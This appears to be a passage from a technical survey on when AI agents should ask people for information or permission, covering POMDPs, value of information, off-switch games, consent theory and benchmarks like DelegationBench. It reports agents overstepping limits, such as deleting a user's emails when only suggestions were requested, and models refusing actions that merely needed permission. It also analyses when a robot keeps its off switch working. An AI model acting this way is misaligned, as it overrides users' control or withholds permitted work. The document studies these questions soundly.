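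For this algorithm, both the number of queries and the regret grow at most in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors in the regret, where n is the number of features that describe a situation. The average regret per step and the ask rate therefore approach zero, but very slowly when n is large:

| Features (n) | How much longer the job must be to halve the bound on the ask rate |
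|---|---|
| 1 | 16 times |
| 2 | 64 times |
| 5 | 4,096 times |
| 10 | about 4.2 million times |

The agent needs an earlier answer near every situation it may meet, so the number of queries grows quickly with the number of features that describe a situation. Ten evenly spaced answers cover one feature to within a tenth of its range, but covering ten features equally finely would take about ten billion. These are upper limits, and an agent that keeps meeting similar situations would need far fewer queries. Plaut and colleagues also suggest starting the agent with a set of recorded examples so that it doesn't have to ask about everything.

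### What the guarantees assume

The mentor must answer every query before the agent acts. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) examines an agent with no mentor. The agent can either follow a policy known to work in familiar situations or do nothing and receive a reward of zero. If it acts, it can gain at most 1 but lose any amount.

Doing nothing is safe, but the agent doesn't learn from it as it would from a query. If every input is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret approaches zero, because the agent cannot learn whether acting is worthwhile without risking a disaster. If the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, a cautious algorithm succeeds. It acts only within a certain distance of familiar situations, and it stops acting where the evidence shows that acting does harm. So caution can partly replace a mentor if the agent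 starts with a policy that works somewhere.

The second assumption is that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. It needs only the distance to the nearest relevant query, not a full description of what makes two situations alike, but even that is a demanding requirement. Two folders may have almost the same name, size and age, even though payroll depends on one of them. If the measure doesn't capture that difference, the agent will treat the payroll folder as familiar and delete it without asking. Plaut and colleagues compare the requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. Asking about unfamiliar cases can still guard against some errors in an agent's own estimates, but the formal guarantee depends on the measure being right. The 2025 paper also assumes the agent can see everything relevant about its situation.

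The third comes from the definition of regret. The agent only has to do about as well as the mentor, so the mentor's mistakes are ignored, as if q were zero. If the mentor is 99.9% safe at each step, they have less than a 1% chance of getting through 5,000 steps safely, so even an agent that is certain to fail would have a regret of less than 0.01. Plaut and colleagues reply that dangerous applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where no such person exists, it may be better to avoid the application. That is reasonable, but it means a designer has to establish separately how good the mentor is.

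### Deferring when the future looks uncertain

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that does not use a measure of similarity. Its real rewards are always between 0 and 1, but it believes that a reward as low as −M is possible, where M is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and believes it could lose a great deal. It hands control to a mentor whenever the value it predicts for its best plan falls to −1 or below.

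As a simplified example, suppose the agent expects either a steady reward of 1 or, with probability h, a permanent reward of −M. The predicted value is 1 − h(1 + M), so it defers when h is at least 2/(1 + M). It defers once the chance of disaster reaches 2% if M is 99, or 0.2% if M is 999. The choice of M therefore sets the agent's caution, much as the ratio c/L does in Chow's rule.

The agent also hands control to the mentor for periods that start at random, so that it can discover good strategies it would not have tried. The chance of starting a period at step t is t^(−1/3), which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000, and the periods slowly get longer. With a discount factor of 0.9, a plausible setting for how far ahead the agent plans, the mentor would be in control about 19% of the time around the millionth step and about 3% around the billionth. That is far too much work for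 a person, but Ebtekar and Cohen allow a trusted AI system to act as the mentor.

They prove that the agent eventually does about as well as the best of several mentors at almost every step, so one poor mentor matters less than in the earlier models. The mentors only have to know a safe action, whereas a person reviewing approval prompts has to recognise every dangerous one.

The safety guarantee covers events that a short computer program could detect, such as the deletion of a live database. The agent's own policy will not cause such an event unless a mentor has caused it first. Once a mentor has deleted a live database, even by accident, the guarantee no longer covers that event. The theory also relies on idealised reasoning that considers every computable explanation of the agent's experience, which no real computer can do exactly.

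## Asking in the middle of a task: partially observable models and timing

In the bandit and mentor models, each query is about the agent's current case. In a long task, the agent also has to choose when to ask. It can ask before it starts, ask later when it knows more, or find the answer itself along the way. If it doesn't ask at the start, it may take steps that are hard to undo before it has the answer.

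### A model of tasks with hidden facts

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a model of a task with several steps in which the agent can't see everything that matters. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, applied methods from operations research to such problems. A POMDP has six parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
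- A, the actions the agent can take
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a changes the state from s to s′
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s
- O, the observations the agent might receive
- Ω(o, s′, a), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on the earlier history. The agent never sees the state itself, so it keeps a belief b and updates it after every step:

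b′(s′) ∝ Ω(o, s′, a) · Σ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

The sum predicts where the action has led, and the first factor corrects the prediction using what the agent observed.

A query is an action that leaves the state unchanged, has a reward of −c, and returns the human's answer as an observation. Let V(b) be the most total reward the agent can expect from belief b until the end of the task. It is the larger of two values:

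Acting: max over a of [R(b, a) + Σ P(o) · V(b after a and o)]

Asking: −c + Σ P(y) · V(b after answer y)

One-step VoI assumes the agent makes its final choice right after the answer. In a POMDP, V also accounts for the questions and actions that may follow.

Suppose an agent is restoring a website from one of two backups, one of which is corrupted. Restoring the wrong backup wastes 10 dollars of work. Asking the administrator, who knows which is good, costs 1 dollar.

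| Chance that Monday's backup is the good one | Loss if it restores Monday's | Loss if it restores Tuesday's | Cost of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $9.50 | $0.50 | $1 | Tuesday's |
| 30% | $7.00 | $3.00 | $1 | Ask |
| 50% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $1 | Ask |
| 95% | $0.50 | $9.50 | $1 | Monday's |

By Chow's rule, the agent should ask when the chance is between c/L and 1 − c/L, here 10% to 90%. If the administrator is wrong 20% of the time, the range shrinks to 30% to 70%. The agent's estimate of that chance changes as it reads logs and checks file sizes, so a question that was worth asking at the start may not be worth asking ten steps later.

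### Where looking one question ahead fails

Some answers are useful only in combination. Suppose an agent must merge two spreadsheets. The dates in each are equally likely to be day first or month first, independently of the other. If the formats match, the agent should paste one sheet into the other. If they differ, it should convert one first. A wrong choice costs 10 dollars, and each question costs 1 dollar.

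| Questions asked | Expected loss from a wrong choice | Cost of questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 | $0 | $5 |
| About one sheet | $5 | $1 | $6 |
| About both sheets | $0 | $2 | $2 |

Learning the format of one sheet leaves the chance of a match at 50%, so either answer alone is worth nothing. The two answers together are worth 5 dollars, or 3 dollars after the cost of asking. The agent that Dong and colleagues built values one question at a time, so with accurate estimates it would ask about neither sheet and make the wrong choice half the time. It could avoid this by coming up with a better question, such as "Do both sheets write dates the same way?", which would gain 4 dollars.

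The same failure occurs with second opinions. Suppose restoring the wrong backup wastes 20 dollars, the agent starts at 50%, and it can ask several administrators, each independently right 80% of the time. After one answer, the agent is 80% sure. A second answer can't improve its choice, because disagreement would only take it back to 50%. An agent that looks one question ahead therefore stops after the first answer. Including the 1 dollar spent on that question, its expected loss is 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 dollars. If it kept asking until one backup was two votes ahead, it would ask 2.9 questions on average and be wrong 5.9% of the time, for an expected loss of about 4.10 dollars.

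Asking repeatedly works only if the answers are independent. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011) point out in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* that a person differs from a noisy sensor because asking the same person again doesn't produce a new observation.

### When the agent can find out for itself

Looking one question ahead can also make an agent ask too soon. Suppose the agent needs to know a file's date format, would lose 5 dollars on average by guessing, and can ask for 3 dollars. The one-step rule gives the question a net value of 2 dollars, so the agent asks. But if the agent has to open the file next anyway, and there is an 80% chance that the contents will show the format, it does better to wait. Asking only when the contents don't show the format costs 0.2 × 3 = 0.60 dollars on average instead of 3. The one-step rule doesn't account for this because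 it compares asking now only with guessing now.

Waiting is safe here because opening a file doesn't commit the agent to anything. If the next step were to send 500 invoices, the agent would have to add the expected cost of correcting them.

In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 19,022 events from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, by where the missing information could be found. In 89.1% of them, the agent could get it from its tools or the company's rules, and in 10.9% it had to come from the user. The shares would probably differ for tasks with fewer records to consult, such as designing a logo.

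To choose between these sources, their system, PROUR, has a model propose five interpretations of what the user wants and predict the next action under each. If the interpretations lead to different actions, the agent asks the user. For example, a "later" flight could mean later that day or on a later date. If the interpretations agree but the next action is still uncertain under each, the agent checks its records. Otherwise it acts. PROUR deals with the user's goal first because the goal can determine which records matter.

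With a small model, Qwen3-8B, as the agent, PROUR completed 28.2% of tasks, averaged across the shop and airline settings. A version that could only ask the user completed 25.2%, one that could only check records completed 22.9%, and the plain agent completed 17.4%. The test had 165 tasks, so the advantage over asking alone is about five tasks and could be due to chance. The advantage over the plain agent is more convincing because it also appeared with two stronger models.

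### Humans as part of the environment

A POMDP can treat a person who answers questions as a source of observations. *Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Armstrong-Crews and Veloso, 2007) starts with the simplest case. The world produces no observations, but an oracle, which may be a human or a very accurate sensor, will reveal the exact state at any time for a fixed penalty. Each answer removes all uncertainty, so the agent only has to plan how long to continue before it asks again. Their algorithm solved a problem with hundreds of thousands of state-action pairs and did far better than an earlier approximate method.

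A simplified example shows how this produces regular check-ins. Suppose that at each step there is a small probability h that the agent's plan stops being right, for instance because the client has changed the order. Only asking reveals this, and each further step on a wrong plan wastes w dollars. If the agent asks every n steps, its average cost per step is about c/n for the questions and hwn/2 for the wasted work. The total is lowest when:

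n = √(2c / (hw))

If h is 0.5% and both c and w are 1 dollar, the agent should ask every 20 steps. If a question costs 4 dollars instead, it should ask every 40 steps.

Rosenthal and colleagues replace the oracle with ordinary people who may be absent or mistaken. In their model, a robot navigating a building can ask the occupants of nearby offices where it is. Each person has a location, a cost of being asked, a probability of answering (availability) and a probability that an answer is right (accuracy). The robot also treats the lack of a reply as an observation. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to be outside either of two offices, whose occupants answer 70% and 40% of the time. If nobody replies, the probability that it is outside the second office rises to 67%.

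The robot therefore has to plan where it can get help as well as when to ask. Rosenthal and colleagues tested this on a map of part of their own building, using availability figures from a study of 78 offices. The planned route was longer than the shortest one but passed more people who were likely to be in their offices. The researchers compared the planned routes but did not report how often a robot would have reached its destination on each.

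They also had a simulated robot learn how available and accurate two people were while it carried out its task. After 5,000 runs, its estimates of availability were 67% and 41%, close to the true values of 70% and 40%. But learning lowered its average score to 3.0 points per run, compared with 4.7 for a robot that always followed its current best plan and 5.6 for one that knew the true figures from the start. A robot that never asked anyone would have earned an expected 5 points.

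The model includes no penalty for a question that nobody answers, on the grounds that it bothered nobody. But when an agent sends a message and waits an hour for a reply, getting no answer can warrant the largest penalty of any outcome.

Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, apply the POMDP to language-model agents that use software tools. The hidden state is the exact command the user wants, including the value of every setting. The agent lists the possible values of each setting and treats them as equally likely. Each answer from the user rules some of them out. If a user asks the agent to call Alex from work and only one Alex in the contacts has a work number, only one possibility remains, so the agent doesn't need to ask.

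The agent scores each question by the expected increase in the probability of the best candidate command, minus a penalty for asking about the same setting again. On 213 ambiguous requests, with GPT-4o as the model, it got 59.7% of commands right and asked 1.4 questions per task. The best alternative got 55.7% right and asked 2.6. The evidence that the agent asks fewer questions is strong, but the gain in accuracy is small relative to the variation between tasks. The agent also asked 1.1 questions per task when the request already contained everything it needed.

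This agent can get missing information only from the user. When Li, Zhang and colleagues tested it on τ-bench with Qwen3-8B, it completed 21.1% of tasks, less than four percentage points above the plain agent.

The formulation gives every wrong command the same loss, so booking the wrong seat is as bad as cancelling the wrong flight. The agent also plans only one question ahead. Suri and colleagues argue in an appendix that successive questions bring diminishing returns, but their formula can give the opposite result. If a command has two unknown settings with ten options each, the agent starts with a 1% chance of being right. The first answer raises this to 10% and the second to 100%, so the second answer adds ten times as much as the first. Their agent would still ask both questions, because the first question about each setting carries no penalty. If each question had a penalty of 0.2,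 the agent would not ask the first, even though both answers together would add 0.99 for a total penalty of 0.4.

### How quickly an answer loses its value

An answer can arrive after the agent has already done the work it would have changed. An agent may spend 30 actions building a report on calendar quarters before it learns that the user meant fiscal ones. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati and colleagues propose a limit on what a late answer can be worth:

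VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) · (1 − C(t))

The commitment, C(t), is the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depended on the missing information. If an answer at the start would have raised the chance of success by 40 percentage points and the commitment is now 60%, an answer now can add at most 16 points.

The bound assumes that the agent can't undo those actions. Its definition of commitment also gives odd results early in a task. If the agent has taken only two actions and both depended on the goal, C(t) is 100% and the bound implies that the answer is worthless, even if the agent could easily start again. Measuring commitment as a share of all the work in the task would avoid this. The researchers did not measure C(t), so their experiment tests the general idea that answers lose value over time, not the bound.

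They ran agents more than 6,000 times on 84 task variants, each missing a piece of information. The missing information concerned the goal, an input such as the location of a data source, a constraint, or the background context. In some runs, the agent never received it. In others, a message supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the model typically needed with full instructions. The agents could not ask questions, so the results show how much an answer helped at each point, regardless of whether the agent would have asked.

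This table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas tests short tasks with software tools, SWE-Bench Pro tests code repairs, and TheAgentCompany tests office work on a simulated company network.

| Tasks | Missing information | Known from the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
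| MCP-Atlas | Input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| TheAgentCompany | Goal | 20% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| TheAgentCompany | Input | 29% | 23% | 21% | 25% | 21% | 21% | 19% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value soon after 10% of the task, while information about inputs keeps some value until about 50%. This pattern comes mainly from MCP-Atlas, and even there the contrast is weaker than their conclusion suggests, because both kinds of information lost about three quarters of their value between 10% and 30% of the task. The gain from learning the goal fell from 38 percentage points to 10, and the gain from learning the input fell from 13 to 3. Those last 3 points are less than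 one extra success among 28 combinations of model and task.

The code repairs don't fit the pattern. An agent that learned the goal 90% of the way through still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for an agent that never learned it. This contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. Perhaps late answers still help here because an agent can rewrite code fairly easily, so its early choices commit it to less.

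Checking the goal within the first few actions is still sensible, since an answer 10% of the way through was never clearly worse than a later one. The results give less support for a fixed deadline, because how long an answer stays useful seems to depend on how much of the work the agent can redo.

### When models ask if left to themselves

The researchers also ran 300 sessions in which agents could ask a simulated user questions at any time. They used seven office tasks from TheAgentCompany, each with some information missing, and warned the agents in the prompt that critical information might be absent.

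| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question | Successful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | – |

Both models that asked questions did so much too late for questions about the goal to help, judging by the MCP-Atlas results. But on the office tasks themselves, learning the goal made no clear difference at any of the five points, so the sessions don't show that asking earlier would have helped. The paper also describes GPT-5.2 as asking too much, which is hard to justify when every task lacked information and the model asked in only about half the sessions. The clearest finding is that Gemini 3 Flash never asked, despite instructions in the prompt to ask for missing details. Newer models have replaced all three, so the figures may not describe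 current agents.

### The cost of exact solutions

A planner that solved the POMDP exactly would handle combinations of questions, waiting and commitment correctly, but the number of situations it has to consider grows exponentially with the number of questions. With 20 possible yes-or-no questions, each may be unasked, answered yes or answered no, which gives about 3.5 billion combinations even before counting the agent's other actions. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) describes this growth and gives an efficient method for a special case in which the unknowns form a chain, such as a machine's condition from hour to hour.

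Finding the best policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-hard in general, so almost certainly no method is fast on every problem. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues note in *Revelations* that, for tasks with no end, no algorithm can always determine whether an agent has a strategy that meets certain simple requirements with probability 1.

Exact planning is possible when the list of candidates is short. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) calculates the smallest average number of questions needed to identify an item in a set C:

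Cost(C) = min over questions of [1 + Σ (|C_r| / |C|) · Cost(C_r)]

Here C_r is the set of items that remain after reply r. A set with one item needs no more questions, and a set with two needs one. A set with three needs 1 + (2/3) × 1 = 1.67 questions on average, because a question that separates one item from the other two identifies the item a third of the time. This measure counts questions but does not account for stakes, so it suits an agent that must identify the item with certainty.

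Larger problems require approximations. QMDP, a common one, chooses an action as if the agent will know the exact state from the next step onwards. This makes planning much easier, but it undervalues a question whose answer would help with many later steps, because it assumes the agent will get that information without asking. The robots in Rosenthal and colleagues' model use QMDP when nobody answers. Armstrong-Crews and Veloso's first fast method for oracular POMDPs also gave up some quality for speed. It rarely found the best plan, so *An approximate algorithm for solving oracular POMDPs* (2008) added lookahead.

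The computation a language-model agent needs grows quickly as it looks further ahead. With five candidate questions and two possible replies to each, looking one question ahead requires 10 imagined beliefs, looking two ahead about 100 more, and looking three ahead about 1,000 more. Dong and colleagues' method prompts the model again for each one. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, avoid examining every sequence of tests by using the statistical properties of large samples to value many tests together. Their approach suits a diagnosis built from many small pieces of evidence better than a choice that depends on two spreadsheets.

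Looking one question ahead can still work well. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested such an agent on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When the agent had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the current user's preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The score counted each preference separately, so most answers were probably useful on their own. The agent also asked all its questions before it made a plan, so the test doesn't show how well it would choose between asking now and asking later.

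A designer can correct some of these errors by giving a one-step agent more options to compare. Treating each pair of questions as a single query adds 45 options if there are ten questions. The agent merging the spreadsheets would then ask both questions. Adding the option to take the next reversible step and then reconsider would stop the agent from asking about a file it was about to open. The agent would still fail to ask three questions that are useful only together.

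## Asking for information and asking for permission

In the partially observable models, a reply changes only what the agent believes. But a reply such as "yes, you may delete it" can change what the agent is allowed to do, even if the agent learns nothing new from it.

### Which file, and may I delete it?

Suppose a user tells an agent to move the final report into an archive folder, and the agent finds two files named final_report.pdf, both edited today. The agent has to ask "Which of the two files do you mean?" because only the user knows.

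Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up the generated files in a downloads folder. The agent finds a thumbnail image that a program created, and it knows that nothing depends on the image. Moving the image to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is a reasonable way to follow the instruction. The agent may still need to ask permission before erasing the image permanently, even though it isn't missing any facts.

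Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, uses cases like these to test language models. Each case has an instruction, some context and one proposed action, and the model picks one of four responses:

- **Act:** the agent has enough permission and information to go ahead.
- **Ask for permission:** the action is clear and possible, but the user should approve it first.
- **Request information:** the agent lacks a fact that it needs to carry out the task.
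- **Refuse:** the agent should not take the action for some other reason, such as that it is harmful.

One difference between asking for information, asking for permission and refusing is what would let the agent continue. An agent that asks for information needs a fact ("the one in Documents"), and one that asks for permission needs a yes. If the agent is right to refuse, neither is enough.

Models sometimes refuse an action when they just need permission for it. Pochampally had two models read the reasons that three other models gave for their choices, but not the choices themselves. In 41 of 146 refusals, both readers judged that the real problem was a lack of permission. A user who receives such a refusal may give up on an action they could simply have approved.

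Some questions ask for both information and permission, such as "Should I send it now or on Monday?", which a yes doesn't answer. In a later test, Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action" whenever an agent stopped to ask something. The agent then acted after 117 of 120 simple permission questions, but after only 65% of questions that offered alternatives and 33% of questions about timing.

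### Permission as information about what the user wants

On one view, a user's permission matters only as evidence that they want the action. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this view mathematically. In the model, a robot is trying to do what is best for a human but is unsure how much an action is worth to her. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

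Suppose the action is worth 10 dollars to the human with probability 0.7 and loses her 20 dollars with probability 0.3. Acting immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 dollar on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who always decides correctly allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 dollars.

The difference of 6 dollars is the VoI of a perfect answer. In general, if U is the value of the action to the human, the gain from waiting over the robot's next-best option is the smaller of two amounts:

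Gain = min(E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0))

The first amount, here 7 dollars, is the gain from waiting for the human rather than switching off, and the second, here 6 dollars, is the gain from waiting rather than acting immediately. Neither can be negative, so a robot never loses on average by waiting for a human who decides correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is Good's theorem again, with the human's decision as the free evidence.

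If the human decides wrongly with probability q, regardless of whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 7(1 − q) − 6q = 7 − 13q dollars. Acting immediately is worth 1 dollar, so waiting is better as long as q is below about 0.46. Even a human who is right only 55% of the time is worth asking. However, asking is free in this game. If a question costs 3 dollars, the limit drops to about 0.23.

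Real people may not make both kinds of mistake equally often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. With one setting of their formula, the human blocks the good action 27% of the time and allows the bad one 12% of the time, and waiting is worth $4.40. Someone who approves out of habit allows bad actions more often than they block good ones. If they allow 97% of good actions and 86% of bad ones, waiting is worth only about $1.60.

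*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) proves that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics, for any pattern of human mistakes and any belief the robot might hold.

The theory also explains why an agent sometimes should not ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler would be a poor judge of when to stop it, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

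### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the human knows everything that the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, an agent has a piece of code that should delete some files. The code suits either the old or the new version of the user's operating system. Only the agent knows which version the code suits, and only the user knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

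| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. Suppose the agent always asks "Shall I run it?" without saying which code it has. A user with the old system should say no, since running the code is worth −1 on average, and a user with the new system should say yes, since running it is worth +2 on average. Always asking therefore averages 1 overall. The agent averages 1.75 if it instead runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, which can crash the computer.

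The agent can remove this conflict by telling the user which code it has when it asks. The user can then make the right choice every time, and always asking gives an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can pass on everything it has observed, at least one optimal policy is to always defer.

They also show that an agent may do better to ask less when the user knows more. In a variant with three system versions, the agent should ask about both kinds of code if the user knows only the first digit of the version number. If the user knows the full number, the agent should ask about only one kind, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. So an agent that starts asking less often hasn't necessarily become less careful.

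They also prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can make every decision alone. So an agent that knows everything its user knows, including what the user wants, never needs to ask.

### Permission as a change in what the agent may do

Medicine seems to work differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts that Plato compared politics to medicine, where a sick man must go to the physician. But the requirement of informed consent gives the patient, who is usually not an expert, a veto over some treatments. Even if an operation would have the same medical results with or without the patient's agreement, most people would say that it is acceptable only with that agreement.

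*The Scope of Consent* describes consent as making permissible certain actions that would otherwise be impermissible. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, uses the name "Gate Opener Model" for the idea that consent is valuable mainly because it gives people control over whether others may act in certain ways. On this model, the user controls whether the agent may take such actions, even if the agent is a better judge of when to take them.

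The power to consent may also belong to someone other than the user, as when a folder belongs to another team. *The Scope of Consent* gives the example of building consent, which an official can grant only because of their role.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, apply this view to AI agents. In their opening example, Emily asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some promotional emails. She loses nothing important, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the agent still did something wrong by making a decision she had kept for herself. They draw on agency law, in which an agent acts on another person's behalf and subject to that person's control.

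### An agent that is certain the user would approve

The two views give different advice to an agent that is certain what the answer would be. Suppose an agent knows that deleting a folder would save its owner 10 dollars and that the owner would agree. Asking costs 3 dollars. A designer can model permission in three ways:

- **As a signal.** The reply matters only as evidence about what the owner wants. This agent has nothing to learn, so it acts.
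- **As a penalty.** Acting without permission has a cost d, for the owner's loss of control and trust. The agent asks if d is greater than the cost of asking. If d is 5 dollars, it asks.
- **As a constraint.** The agent may not act without permission, whatever it expects to gain. It asks, provided that the action is worth the cost of asking.

The models predict different behaviour as the situation changes:

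| Situation | Signal | Penalty of $5 | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner can reply immediately | Act | Ask | Ask |
| Waiting for a reply costs another $8 | Act | Act | Do nothing |
| The owner has already said no | Act | Act | Do nothing |

In the second row, asking would leave the owner 1 dollar worse off than doing nothing. Acting without permission is worth 10 dollars in the signal model and 5 dollars in the penalty model, but the constraint rules it out.

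The third row is the most worrying for the signal model. An agent that is certain the action is good can only conclude that the owner was wrong to refuse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain of the human's preferences has a reason to wait only if the human never decides wrongly. If the human is wrong 1% of the time, waiting for approval of an action worth $10 is worth $9.90. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that estimates a person's preferences from what they communicate. If the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

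A defender of the signal model can reply that people also want to be asked, so an agent that understands its user will count the user's loss of control as a harm. This is a good reply to the first row, but it turns the signal model into the penalty model, in which a large enough gain still outweighs a refusal. A higher penalty for acting after a refusal would fix the third row at these stakes. But if the agent believed the action was worth 10,000 dollars, the penalty would have to be larger still, and the agent's belief could be wrong.

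The constraint has the opposite weakness, since it can block justified action in an emergency. Most people think it right to pull a stranger back from a collapsing bridge without asking. But suppose an agent notices an attacker copying a company's files at night, has no authority to disconnect the server, and nobody is awake to give it. A strict constraint would forbid it to disconnect the server. A designer can have the company authorise certain emergency actions in advance, but someone has to think of them first.

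*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a system that predicts which permissions users will grant. A sufficiently accurate prediction makes asking unnecessary in the signal model, but not in the constraint model, because the user has not agreed to anything. Even philosophers who think that consent can be a purely mental act, a view that *Permissive consent* calls mentalism, require the person to perform that act.

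The two models can be reconciled in practice because a person can authorise a procedure instead of each decision (*The Axiom of Consent*, 2026). A user might tell the agent to delete anything it is at least 99% sure they would let it delete. An agent that is certain of approval then has permission under that rule, so it can act under both models. But the agent has to update its predictions as the user's willingness to grant permission changes. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* also found that people became significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent made a mistake, so a prediction based on earlier approvals could be too optimistic.

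### How far a permission reaches

Even under a constraint, an agent has to estimate the probability s that an earlier instruction already covers what it is about to do. In the penalty model, the expected penalty for acting is (1 − s)d, so an agent that is sure the action itself is good should ask when (1 − s)d > c. If d is $5 and c is $3, it should ask when s is below 40%. A designer who treats permission as a constraint would set a much higher minimum for s, such as 99%, and the agent could not lower it for an action that looks profitable.

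Permission for one kind of action may not extend to another, and it can lapse. *The Axiom of Consent* warns that a delegation still in place doesn't prove that the person still agrees to it. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) studied this problem in eight commercial agents and demonstrated in three systems that a user's legitimate approval remained usable after the situation that justified it had changed. Matching approvals to actions more precisely reduced the problem but did not remove it, because time still passes between the approval and the action.

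*Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of software practitioners, recommends separating what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and keeping the agent's limits in place when it changes its plan. An agent with access to a whole mailbox can delete any message in it, but a user who asks for suggestions hasn't asked it to delete any.

Standing rules could in principle settle many permissions in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, and another had a model review them. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting,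 and reading private information.

The rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than individual approval (95% interval 8 to 32) and 15 points less than the reviewing model (3 to 26). This was mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. In this group, 148 excessive actions went ahead, and participants had approved 133 of them when asked.

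The 133 may not all have been failures of permission. Yan counts an action as overreach if it falls outside the original request, but someone who understands an extra action and approves it has extended that request. The approvals are a problem only where people didn't read or understand what they were approving. The simulated day also involved no real money or messages, so participants had less reason to object.

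### What makes models ask for permission

*DelegationBench* tests which features of a case affect a model's choice. It contains 156 cases, including 48 matched pairs meant to differ in only one feature. In one pair, for example, the agent proposes the same calendar change both times, but the request is "Move Project Sync to 3 PM" in one version and only to look for conflicts in the other. Pochampally ran each of ten models five times on every case. Three computer science students also labelled the cases.

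This table shows how far the share of "act" responses fell when each feature changed. The last column is based on the label most annotators chose.

| Change | Models (percentage points) | Annotators (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked for something narrower | 78 to 100 | 8 |
| The action can't be undone | 17 to 63 | 10 |
| A mistake would be more costly | 0 to 65 | 10 |
| Other people will see the result | −2 to 17 | 0 |

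The scope of the request worked almost as a constraint on the models, which rarely took an action the user hadn't asked for. But most annotators would have acted in 8 of the 12 cases where the action went beyond the request, perhaps because they thought the user would want it.

The effects of stakes and reversibility are less certain. In 13 of those 24 pairs, something besides stakes or reversibility also changed, such as whether the task could succeed. Excluding the flawed pairs reduced the measured effect of stakes from 42 points to 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol but raised it from 65 to 100 for Claude Opus 4.8. The annotators' small response to stakes is also hard to interpret, because they would have acted in only 10% of the low-stakes versions, which left little room for a decrease when the stakes were higher.

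The annotators' answers are a weak standard for judging the models because the annotators agreed only moderately with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.54 on whether to act and 0.44 on which of the four responses to choose. So people who know they need to ask may still disagree about whether they are asking for a fact or for permission.

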